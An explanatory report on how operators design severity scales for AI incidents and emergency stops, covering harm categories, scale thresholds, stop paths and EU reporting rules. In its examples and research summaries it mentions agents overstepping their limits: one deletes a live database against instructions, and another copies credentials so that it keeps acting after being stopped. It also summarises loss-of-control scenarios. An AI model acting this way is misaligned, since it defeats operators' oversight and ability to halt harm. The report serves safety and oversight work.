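# Severity levels for AI incidents and emergency stops for deployed AI systems: design and testing

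## What an AI incident, a severity level and an emergency stop are

When a deployed AI system misbehaves, the organisation that runs it (its operator) has to decide how bad the incident is and what to switch off. Operators give each incident a severity level, often a number from 1 to 5, that ranks it by how much harm it has done or could do. They also need an emergency stop, which the press calls a kill switch. This is a control that halts the system or cuts off its ability to act.

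It helps a great deal to agree in advance which response goes with each severity level, so that whoever assigns the level already knows what to do. This saves time. Atlassian, which sells incident-management software, says in its guide *Understanding incident severity levels* that a team without agreed levels is likely to spend the first crucial minutes of a major incident working out how important it is and who should handle it. Agreeing on responses in advance also helps people act under pressure. The cost of stopping a commercial service is immediately visible, while the harm is usually still uncertain when the first signals arrive, so a person who decides from scratch has good excuses to wait. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

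Microsoft's security team argues that a good severity framework guides judgment but cannot replace it, because so much depends on who is affected and how. That is a fair objection to a purely mechanical rule, but a weaker one to a default that responders can apply without having to argue for it during an incident, and can go beyond when the facts call for it.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws and split events by whether harm has happened. An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

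- injury or damage to people's health, which includes mental health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation

The definition is broad on purpose. It covers deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, and trouble that arises from two AI systems interacting.

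An AI incident is *serious* if it involves a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious form of any of the other harms. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes a power failure that engineers reverse within a day, though any deaths it caused would still make the incident serious. A serious incident is an AI *disaster* if it also disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

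An **AI hazard** is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, but the narrower term is still useful because a hazard may be ongoing, while a **near miss** is over. A near miss almost caused harm, but someone's action or luck prevented it. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a company's live database and fails only because its password expired that morning. The attempt is a near miss. If the agent is still running and somebody renews the password, the agent is a hazard that can still be stopped.

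These definitions do not set a threshold for "serious". Perset and Aranda say that judging seriousness is highly context-dependent and leave it to each jurisdiction. Their annex lists eleven dimensions of harm, including reversibility, geographic scale and recurrence, but gives no threshold for any of them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the definitions of incident and hazard unchanged and expressly leaves out guidance on corrective action. An operator who adopts the OECD's vocabulary therefore knows what counts as an incident, but still has to write the harm criteria (observable conditions, often numbers) that determine its severity level.

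Security specialists define incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on an AI system, such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data, from harm caused by an AI system's misuse or malfunction. Its working definition of the first category includes events that "imminently" endanger a system's security, while its definition of the second requires actual harm. The imminent theft of a model is therefore an incident in the cybersecurity sense, but at most a hazard in the OECD's. Operators with both a security team and a safety team will probably encounter both usages. This report uses the OECD's terms.

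### Severity, likelihood, urgency and priority

Severity should measure only the amount of harm, but software teams often let three other considerations affect it. In an invented example, a pharmacy's chatbot has begun to give the wrong dose for a children's medicine in some of its answers.

| Term | What it measures | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm the event has done or could do | High: a child could die |
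| Likelihood | The chance that the harm happens | Perhaps low: few parents ask, and many check the label |
| Urgency | How fast the harm grows if nobody acts | High while the chatbot still answers questions about doses |
| Repair priority | Which fault engineers fix first | High now, lower once the operator has switched off answers about doses |

Perset and Aranda note that risk combines likelihood and severity. Multiplying the two is fine for planning, but a responder who sees only the product during an incident cannot tell a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths from a near-certain single death. These have about the same expected toll but may call for very different stops.

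Atlassian defines severity as impact and priority as urgency, and the two can differ. A typo in a homepage headline does almost no damage, but the business may want it fixed at once. A crash that affects 0.05% of users is severe for them but may still wait behind problems with wider reach. PagerDuty's *Incident Severity Classification*, another vendor's guide, recommends using a matrix to work out priority from impact and urgency. Atlassian also advises companies to consider the size of their technical team, their on-call schedules and the frequency of incidents when setting severity levels. That may be sensible for a website with a handful of engineers, but it makes no sense for harm to people, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous when nobody is on call.

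Recording severity, urgency and repair priority separately also keeps the incident record accurate. When a stop works, urgency drops within minutes, and repair priority often drops too. Severity should stay the same, because the stop doesn't change the harm already done or the harm the fault could have done. A team that uses one number for all three will tend to lower it after a successful stop, and people who read the record later will think a serious incident was minor.

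### The parts of a deployed AI system

"Switching off the AI" can mean many things, because a deployed system has several parts and different organisations may control them. The model is a set of **weights**, the numbers that training produces, stored in files. Any sufficiently powerful machine with a copy of the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and the machines that do it are **inference servers**.

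*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how these fit together on a Microsoft platform. A customer's request first reaches an access gateway. A load balancer then picks a healthy machine with spare capacity, and an inference engine on that machine, which has already loaded the weights, computes the answer. Separate software, the control plane, holds the settings for all of this, including which model serves which traffic. It is a natural place for a rollback, which replaces a model or setting with an earlier version.

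One model often runs in many places at once. Anthropic serves its Claude models through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, on three kinds of chips, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A change may reach one platform days after another.

A model that only answers questions needs little more than this. An agent also needs a **harness**, the software that lets a model act in a loop, call tools and start other agents. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the basic loop. The harness sends the model its instructions and a task. The model replies with a structured request to use a tool, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar entry. The tool runs, and the model then requests another tool or gives a final answer. Yagubyan's harness allowed ten rounds. Commercial harnesses can run for far longer, on the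 operator's servers or on a customer's computer.

**Tools** turn a model's text into actions, and they usually need **credentials**, the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. Stopping the model does not disable its credentials. If an agent has copied a key, the copy can still be used, and a separate program the agent launched with the key can keep running after every inference server has stopped.

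**Customers' systems** also depend on the model, such as a hospital's message sorting, a bank's fraud checks or another company's product built on the same interface. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security risk in critical infrastructure, argues that incident teams there must treat prompts, retrieval sources (the documents that a system looks up before it answers), tool permissions and decision authority as primary objects of an incident, alongside the model and its data. The faulty part may therefore be a poisoned document or an overly broad permission, and stopping the model may shut down more than the fault requires without fixing it.

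### Why outage-based levels fit AI poorly

Most software companies already have severity levels, but these rarely cover a harmful answer from an AI system. O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. Defining an Incident and Its Lifecycle* gives the ordinary definition of an incident as an unplanned interruption in a service or a reduction in its quality, and reduced quality could include a harmful answer. Atlassian's top severity level covers a service that is down for all customers, a privacy breach or lost customer data. Its lower levels range from a service that is down for some customers to a minor inconvenience. PagerDuty's example of the highest level is a login and shopping-cart failure that affects more than half of users and costs over $100,000 an hour.

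An AI model can be fully available and still do harm. Ranganathan and colleagues analysed 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025, and their breakdown lists all of them under an HTTP error code, the number a web server returns when it cannot complete a request. Automatic monitoring caught about 74% of them. An answer with dangerous medical advice would normally return code 200, which means success, so an alarm based on error codes would not detect it. The study was about reliability, and a company that used the same kind of scale to classify AI incidents would miss harmful answers.

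An operator that deliberately stops a dangerous model causes a top-level incident on Atlassian's list, because the service is down for all customers, while the harm that prompted the stop may have no level at all. This gives engineers who are judged on uptime a reason not to stop the model.

An AI system's errors can also vary from one run to the next. In ordinary incident response, engineers reproduce a failure by repeating the input that caused it, fix the defect, and repeat the input to confirm the fix. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a harmful answer once may produce a harmless one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. When each model gave only its single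 most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the answers, and over so many samples its mistakes will account for some of those marked harmful, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

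Agents also vary from run to run. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks and scored how similar the runs were, from 0 to 1. The order of tools scored 0.87, but the arguments agents gave those tools scored only 0.69. The models are now old, and the differences in arguments did not significantly affect whether the task succeeded. They matter more in an incident investigation, because the arguments determine which file an agent deletes or who receives an email. One clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that a fault is gone. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends watch periods after each stage of a fix for this reason.

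The last difficulty is that harm can be spread very thinly. Angell and colleagues calculate that if a model handles *n* = 1,000,000 queries a day and each has a probability *ε* = 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is *nε* = 1 a day. (The chance of at least one on a given day, 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, is about 63%.) At two billion queries a day, the same rate gives 2,000 harmful outputs a day. A rule that triggers only when a tenth or a half of users are harmed will never trigger at this rate.

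Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. They measured potential, not confirmed harm. At a rate of one in two thousand, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 50,000 such conversations a day, with no start time and no spike on a graph. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call harms of this sort "standing conditions". Severity levels designed for outages don't cover them, but the OECD's wording can, since a "series of events" can be an incident and small incidents can add up to a serious one.

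### Emergency stop, stop path and safe state

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026) describes an emergency stop as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. The decision to stop usually comes before anyone has proof. Stops can act at many levels, such as a chip's power supply, a network connection or a piece of software, and at each level they can be narrow or broad, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre. A broader stop shuts down more of the harmful activity but also disrupts more legitimate work, so the explainer recommends that whoever orders a stop look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident.

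Each measure also has an owner, the party with technical control of it, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The **stop path** is everything between the decision to stop and the end of the system's effects: the person with the authority, the colleague who answers the phone, the software that carries the command, the credentials that somebody must revoke and the machines that must halt. A stop is best judged by the time it takes, from the first signal of trouble until someone has verified that the effects have ended. Refusing new requests at a gateway within a second helps little if an agent that is already running keeps its credentials for another hour.

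A **safe state** is the condition an operator puts a system into when stopping it, chosen so that the stop itself does not cause harm. A chatbot that writes poems can simply be switched off. Cutting off an agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases could leave both copies incomplete, so it may be safer to let it finish or undo the current step while preventing it from starting new ones. Machinery designers have long distinguished an immediate cut of power from a controlled halt for similar reasons. For systems that other organisations rely on, *SoK* calls for a degraded or manual fallback. If a hospital's AI sorts incoming messages by urgency, the safe state might be a plain queue that nurses read in order, which is safe only if enough nurses are on shift to read it.

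## Writing severity levels with measurable harm criteria

A severity scale is a table with a column for each kind of harm and a row for each level. Each cell holds a harm criterion that a responder can check against the facts. The writer has to choose the kinds of harm, set the number of levels, write the criteria, and decide how to combine the scores from different columns into a single level. The last step causes most of the problems, but published scales also contain mistakes in the earlier steps.

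### Choosing the harm categories

Safety engineers have traditionally counted physical harm to people, property and the environment. Many governments and researchers now consider this necessary but not sufficient for AI, according to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025).

A good place to start is a public list of harm categories that has gone through several versions. It began at CSET, the Georgetown centre, where Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, divided harm into tangible and intangible. A third party can observe tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost wages, and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm usually can't be seen directly. If a child watches a violent video, an observer can see the video and perhaps the child's tears, but the child may be harmed without crying. The framework grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 reports in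 the public AI Incident Database. It suggests common categories, lets users add their own and includes an "Other" category for new kinds of harm. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a later version.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, added a severity scale with ten categories taken from CSET's list, and used a language model to rate the incidents in the database. That work became the AI Incident Tracker at MIT. The current scale, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes, has 13 categories, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic:

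- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental damage
- toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and loss of privacy
- three categories that the tracker added to the original ten: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse

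Few operators need all 13 harm categories. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, is unlikely to damage democratic norms. But a harm with no column gets no score, so "Other" is worth keeping even in a short list.

Two features of the tracker suit a database better than an incident team. It rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs. Its Negligible level (1) also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A score of 1 may mean that the harm was tiny, that there was none, or that nobody reported any. An operator should record "none found" and "unknown" separately, because unknown harm still needs to be investigated.

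### Choosing the number of levels and filling in the cells

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds. To give the experts a shared understanding of "severe", the team adapted the CSET and Mylius categories into a table of ten harms and five severity levels. Four of the ten columns follow.

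| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
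| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

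Saeri and colleagues chose five levels to keep the scale concrete without overloading the people using it. An operator can apply a stricter test by keeping a boundary between two levels only if responders would act differently on either side of it.

A single death is worth checking against any severity scale, because it is the case operators will least want to argue about during an incident. This scale puts it at level 3, the same as 99 deaths, a loss of $1 million or a leak of 1,001 people's data, but the word "casualties" leaves some doubt. Emergency services normally count the injured as casualties, so three badly injured people fit both level 2 ("no loss of life") and level 3. Writing "deaths" instead would remove the ambiguity.

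The money column has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. During a pilot with six experts, testers thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophe, so the team raised it to $100 billion but left level 4 ending at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap but judged that a sixth level would not be worth the extra effort for the experts. The gap is acceptable in a survey about the next five years, but one lower on the scale would leave a responder unable to assign a level to an incident. The simplest way to avoid gaps is to define each level only by its minimum. If level 3 starts at $1 million and level 4 at $100 million, any loss between those amounts is level 3.

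The last column has no numbers, so two people will struggle to agree on where "systemic" discrimination ends and "widespread" discrimination begins, though they can agree on a count of leaked records.

### How far apart the levels should be

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and size of accidents. Its severity scale has six levels, and the gaps between them widen as severity increases.

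| Level | Deaths, from | Multiple of the level below | Printed dollar equivalent, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | | $10 million |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 Severe | 700 | 35 | $7 billion |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | 57 | $40 billion |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | 88 | $35 trillion |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 143 | $400 trillion |

The top of each severity level is the top of the level below multiplied by the next Fibonacci number, where each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. Level 1 ends at 21, the eighth Fibonacci number. Level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714, level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270, level 4 at 39,270 × 89 ≈ 3.5 million, and level 5 at 3.5 million × 144 ≈ 500 million. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence that accelerates because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one.

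Widening steps let a short scale cover a large range of death tolls. With a constant factor of 20, the sixth level would begin at 3.2 million deaths instead of 500 million. Wide steps also make sense because nobody can forecast very large death tolls precisely enough to justify fine divisions.

The drawback is that a single level can cover a wide range of harm. Level 3 runs from 700 deaths to almost 40,000, so a response that cut the toll from 30,000 to 1,000 would not change the level. Four of the six levels start at 700 deaths or more, which leaves two for nearly everything an ordinary operator will see. Wisakanto and colleagues designed the scale to compare threats to society, and it works for that. But an operator who used it unchanged would have to rate a customer's death as level 1, "marginal but non-trivial", and would find no level for an injury in the deaths row. The levels in the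 Delphi table also widen sharply, with level 4 covering 100 to a million deaths.

Somebody should check the numbers in each row of thresholds. Most of the dollar figures follow a rate of $10 million per death. At that rate level 4 should begin at $400 billion, but the printed figure is $40 billion, which looks like a slip. Level 6 would begin at $5,000 trillion, so the printed $400 trillion may be a deliberate ceiling. In the row for job losses, level 4 begins at 12 million people out of work for a year and level 5 at 15,000. Read literally, 15,000 people losing work for a year would be a level 5 incident, the same level as a world war.

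### Why level numbers cannot be added

Level numbers are ranks, so they show which incident is worse but not by how much. Suppose two incidents cost $600,000 each. Both are level 2 in the Delphi table. Adding their levels gives 4, and level 4 means at least $100 million of harm. The true total is $1.2 million, which is level 3. The sum is wrong because the thresholds rise by multiplication, so adding levels works like adding exponents.

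Averages have a similar problem, because they can hide real differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to spread 100 points across the five levels for each risk, and published the mean level. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics among developers both had a mean of 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm over five years and the second 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this particular difference may be noise.

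Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, scored language models' medical answers for six kinds of risky language, such as dosage instructions, and took the highest score because "severity is ordinal, not additive". But Doshi averaged three automatic judges' scores within each category, and averaging, like adding, treats ranks as quantities. An operator who wants to combine harms should add the deaths, dollars or records, and then look up the severity level of the total.

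### The highest category, or how many categories

If levels can't be added, the usual alternative is to take the highest. Wisakanto and colleagues do this with their risk levels so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. On the Delphi study's dashboard, the research group MIT FutureTech told the experts to do the same for risks that could cause several types of harm.

An invented incident shows what this rule misses. A city's AI agent for managing housing benefits wrongly suspends $900 payments to each of 4,000 families for a month, mostly families with foreign surnames, and sends 20,000 claimants' files to the wrong people. The incident loosely resembles a Dutch case described by Hoffmann and Frase, in which a tax authority using a fraud model wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on child-care benefits. The table compares the incident's score on the Delphi scale with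 the score for an incident in which a shop's pricing agent loses the same amount of the shop's own money.

| | Benefits agent | Pricing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 3 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Differential treatment | 3 | 1 |
| Physical harm | 1 | 1 |
| **Highest category** | **3** | **3** |
| **Categories at level 3** | **3** | **1** |

The highest-category rule gives both incidents the same level, although few people would say they were equally bad. Gomez and colleagues met this problem when they scored real cases of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots. Both reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe.

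Counting the affected categories catches the difference. Doshi reports such a count alongside the highest score and calls it breadth. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also counts incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories, and found that their number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. (The reports are voluntary, so some of the rise may come from more reporting.)

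But breadth depends on how finely a scale divides harm into categories. The MIT scale has separate columns for differential treatment and civil rights, so one act of discrimination can count twice. Going from ten categories to 13 can raise an incident's breadth even though the incident is the same. A reasonable compromise is to start from the level of the most severe category and let breadth raise it by one at most. A category should count towards breadth only if its harm would remain after the others were remedied. For example, repaying the families would not get their files back, so the loss of the files would count separately.

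### Harm that happened and harm that could have

CSET's first taxonomy, preserved on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, put actual and near harm on one scale. Its "Severe" level includes incidents in which a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A fatal crash and a near miss can therefore get the same rating, and readers have to check a separate field to find out whether anyone died. Hoffmann and Frase later separated actual from potential harm, much as the OECD separates incidents from hazards.

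An operator needs to score both actual and potential harm, because scoring only actual harm would delay the response until somebody got hurt. Gomez and colleagues scored a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. They gave it 2 to 3 for the harm that had occurred, but 4 to 5 for what an attacker could have done with the database.

Potential harm has no natural limit. Responders can imagine a way for almost any agent with internet access to cause a death, and a team that rates every incident at the top level will soon ignore the ratings. Responders can instead score the worst harm they can trace, step by step from the known facts, if the system runs unchanged for another day. They should record this score next to the score for actual harm and not overwrite either.

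### Harm that is hard to stop or impossible to undo

A single severity score also leaves out how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, added this as a second measure in their work on loss of control over AI. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further damage and to halt the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, rather than standing the fallen ones back up.

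A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their cost in dollars. It defines three degrees of lost control. *Deviation* is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. A coding agent that wiped a company's live database against instructions counts only as a deviation. *Bounded* loss of control is very damaging, and people can contain it only at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

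The scenarios described persistence so briefly that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for it and for severity. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the graph provides no evidence that persistence adds anything to severity. Stix and colleagues consider the two roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but they can easily differ in an operator's incidents. An agent that sends $5 million to the wrong account has done serious damage, but the event is over. An agent that has copied its credentials to a machine nobody can find may have caused no harm yet, but may be very hard to stop. Operators can also measure persistence directly, by timing how long a stop takes.

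Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate criterion and check it in four layers: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society. The first two are close to persistence, and the last two concern whether anyone can undo the damage. For example, an operator can restore a deleted database from a backup but can't make a leaked medical record secret again.

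The Delphi table includes reversibility only in its column for environmental damage. Raising the level of every irreversible harm would count permanence twice for deaths and leaks, since their criteria already assume it. Reversibility makes more sense as an adjustment for losses of money, property and services, which an operator can sometimes restore in full.

### Vulnerable victims, distress and loss of dignity

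Total financial loss may not reflect how severely a loss affects the person who bears it. Under the Delphi table, a family's loss of its entire savings of $9,000 counts as negligible harm. Adding a criterion for the largest loss to any one person, measured for instance in weeks of income, fixes this without requiring anyone to decide who is vulnerable.

Other harms are worse because of who the victim is. CSET's second taxonomy in the AI Incident Database has a separate question about whether a minor was involved, and the MIT scale gives child sexual exploitation its own category. An operator could also raise the level for harm to children or patients. This should apply only when they make up most of the victims or were the target, because every large consumer service has children and sick people among its users and the level would otherwise always be raised.

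Distress and loss of dignity are harder, because they have no unit. Gomez and colleagues found that the main harms in their deepfake and chatbot cases did not match any existing severity description. Adding a column for psychological harm, as the MIT team did, gives such harms a place but doesn't say what separates level 2 from level 4. Two methods can help:

- **Count something observable that goes with the harm.** Nobody can measure humiliation, but an operator can count the identifiable people in sexual images, the hours an image stayed public, or the users who needed emergency help after a conversation.
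- **Write an example into the cell.** For instructions about treatment, Doshi's scale gives "stop your insulin" a 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse a 1. A responder can then ask which example the new case resembles more.

The people in the worst distress may never complain, so a count of complaints is only a minimum. Examples still require judgement, and Mylius found that ratings varied more in the qualitative categories than in the numerical ones. Even so, leaving such harms out because they are hard to measure would be worse, since it amounts to scoring them as zero.

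### Whether one scale makes unlike harms comparable

Mylius does not treat levels in different categories as equivalent. A 3 for privacy is worse than a 2 for privacy, but it is not meant to equal a 3 for physical harm. This is a reply to the objection that a row containing both a death and a $1 million loss appears to put a price on a life, and that a row that also contains discrimination compares things with no common measure. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their levels may not match across columns. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million in the same row.

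This reply works for a database, whose users can read each column separately. It stops working when somebody rates an incident by its highest-scoring category or attaches the same response to every level 3. Each row then equates a number of deaths with a sum of money, even if its designers didn't intend that. The thresholds in the Delphi table imply $1 million per death at level 3 (one death, or $1 million) and at level 4 (100 deaths, or $100 million), but only $100,000 at level 5 (a million deaths, or $100 billion). The $10 billion threshold used before the pilot would have implied $10,000. Presumably nobody meant to value each life less as the death toll rises. Wisakanto and colleagues set out to make their levels equivalent across types of harm, and they state their usual rate of $10 million per death, so readers can at least dispute it.

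An operator could avoid the comparison by keeping a separate scale and set of responses for each kind of harm, but responders would then have to work with several scales at once. In practice an operator has one team on call and one service to stop, so it will compare harms anyway. It can, however, claim only that the events in a row deserve the same response, not that they are equally bad. Someone senior should still calculate the implied exchange rates and approve them before an incident occurs.

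### A model scale for an operator

The scale below is an illustration for a company that runs a chatbot or an agent for the public. The numbers are invented, and the law may set different reporting thresholds. Each entry is a minimum, and an incident reaches a level by meeting any one of that level's entries. Level 5 is the worst. Many software teams number outages the other way, with 1 as the worst, and a company should not use both directions.

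| Level | Bodily harm | Money | Personal data | Distress and dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First aid | Any loss | A leak that identifies nobody | Abusive output that only the user saw |
| 2 | One person needs a doctor | $10,000 in total, or a week's income for one person | One identifiable person | Output that degrades an identifiable person and that others saw |
| 3 | One person admitted to hospital | $1 million in total, or six months' income for one person | 1,000 people, or one person's medical records | A sexual image of an identifiable adult, or one user who needs emergency help after a conversation |
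| 4 | One death or permanent disability | $100 million | 1 million people | A sexual image of a child, or 1,000 people harmed as at level 3 |
| 5 | Ten deaths | $1 billion | 100 million people | 100,000 people harmed as at level 3 |

Four rules go with it:

1. Score the harm known to have happened, then the worst harm that responders can trace from the facts if the system runs unchanged for another 24 hours. The incident's level is the highest score in either set.
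2. Treat events with the same cause within 30 days as one incident, and add up their deaths, dollars and records before looking up the level.
3. Raise the level by one, once only and never to level 5, if three separate kinds of harm share the highest score, if most victims are children, patients or people who depend on the service, if the operator cannot stop the harm within an hour, or if it cannot restore lost money, property or services.
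4. Write "unknown" where nobody has checked.

The scale puts a single death and a $100 million loss at the same level, level 4. This leaves three lower levels for the incidents that operators see most often. The loss treated as equivalent to a death is deliberately ten times the one Wisakanto and colleagues use, because a company can often recover or insure a financial loss. A company whose system decides who gets a loan, a job or a benefit would also need a column for discrimination.

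The pharmacy chatbot that gave wrong doses scores "unknown" for actual harm until somebody contacts the parents, but it is a level 4 incident from the start because it scores 4 for potential harm: a child could die within the day. The benefits agent scores 3 for money and 3 for personal data, and rises to 4 because the families depended on the payments. The shop's pricing error stays at 3 if the shop can recover the money and rises to 4 if it can't. Some operators will think level 4 is too high for a loss that fell only on the shop, and they could limit the fourth condition in rule 3 to losses that fall on other people.

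## The legal thresholds and deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents work as severity scales. Each law lists the harms that must be reported and sets a deadline for reporting them to an authority. Operators set their own internal thresholds, which often differ from the legal ones. The pharmacy chatbot, for example, is at level 4 on the model scale, but most reporting laws require no report until someone is harmed.

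### The EU AI Act's "serious incident"

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the text after the amendments of July 2026. Article 3(49) defines a **serious incident** as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
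- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

This closely follows the OECD's definition, except that the OECD counts only *serious* violations of rights.

Article 73 sets the deadlines. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. (A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses it.) The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, as soon as it finds that the system probably caused the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

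- two days for a disruption of infrastructure under (b), or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for everything else

A power failure therefore has a shorter deadline than a death. This makes more sense if the deadlines reflect urgency, since a damaged grid or a breach in several countries may need an immediate official response. Operators should not use the order of the deadlines to rank harms by severity.

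The Act does not define "serious" harm to health or property, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives some criteria. Serious harm to health can include a hospital stay, or medical treatment that prevents a lasting impairment. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Under a literal reading, a robot that wrecks a €300 bicycle has caused serious harm to property, although the draft also says that assessments should generally consider scale and monetary value. For fundamental rights, the draft restores a threshold that the Act left out, so that only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale are reportable.

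The draft also counts the loss of patient records or financial transactions as "irreversible" if nobody can reliably reconstruct them. If the provider doesn't know after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report anyway. This rule is a good model for internal severity scales because it keeps uncertainty from delaying the report.

The Commission opened a consultation on the draft in September 2025. It had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which describes the law after the July amendments.

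### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. They did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists as in force since 2 August 2026.

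The text is less clear than that. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed rules. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before those rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every high-risk system now on the market, because no design change will count for at least another year. A regulator could reply that lawmakers would have listed Article 73 with the postponed rules if they had wanted to postpone it. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a provider that doesn't report probably has a good defence, but that is a poor reason to be unprepared to report. The exemption will also be short-lived for hosted systems whose designs change every few months.

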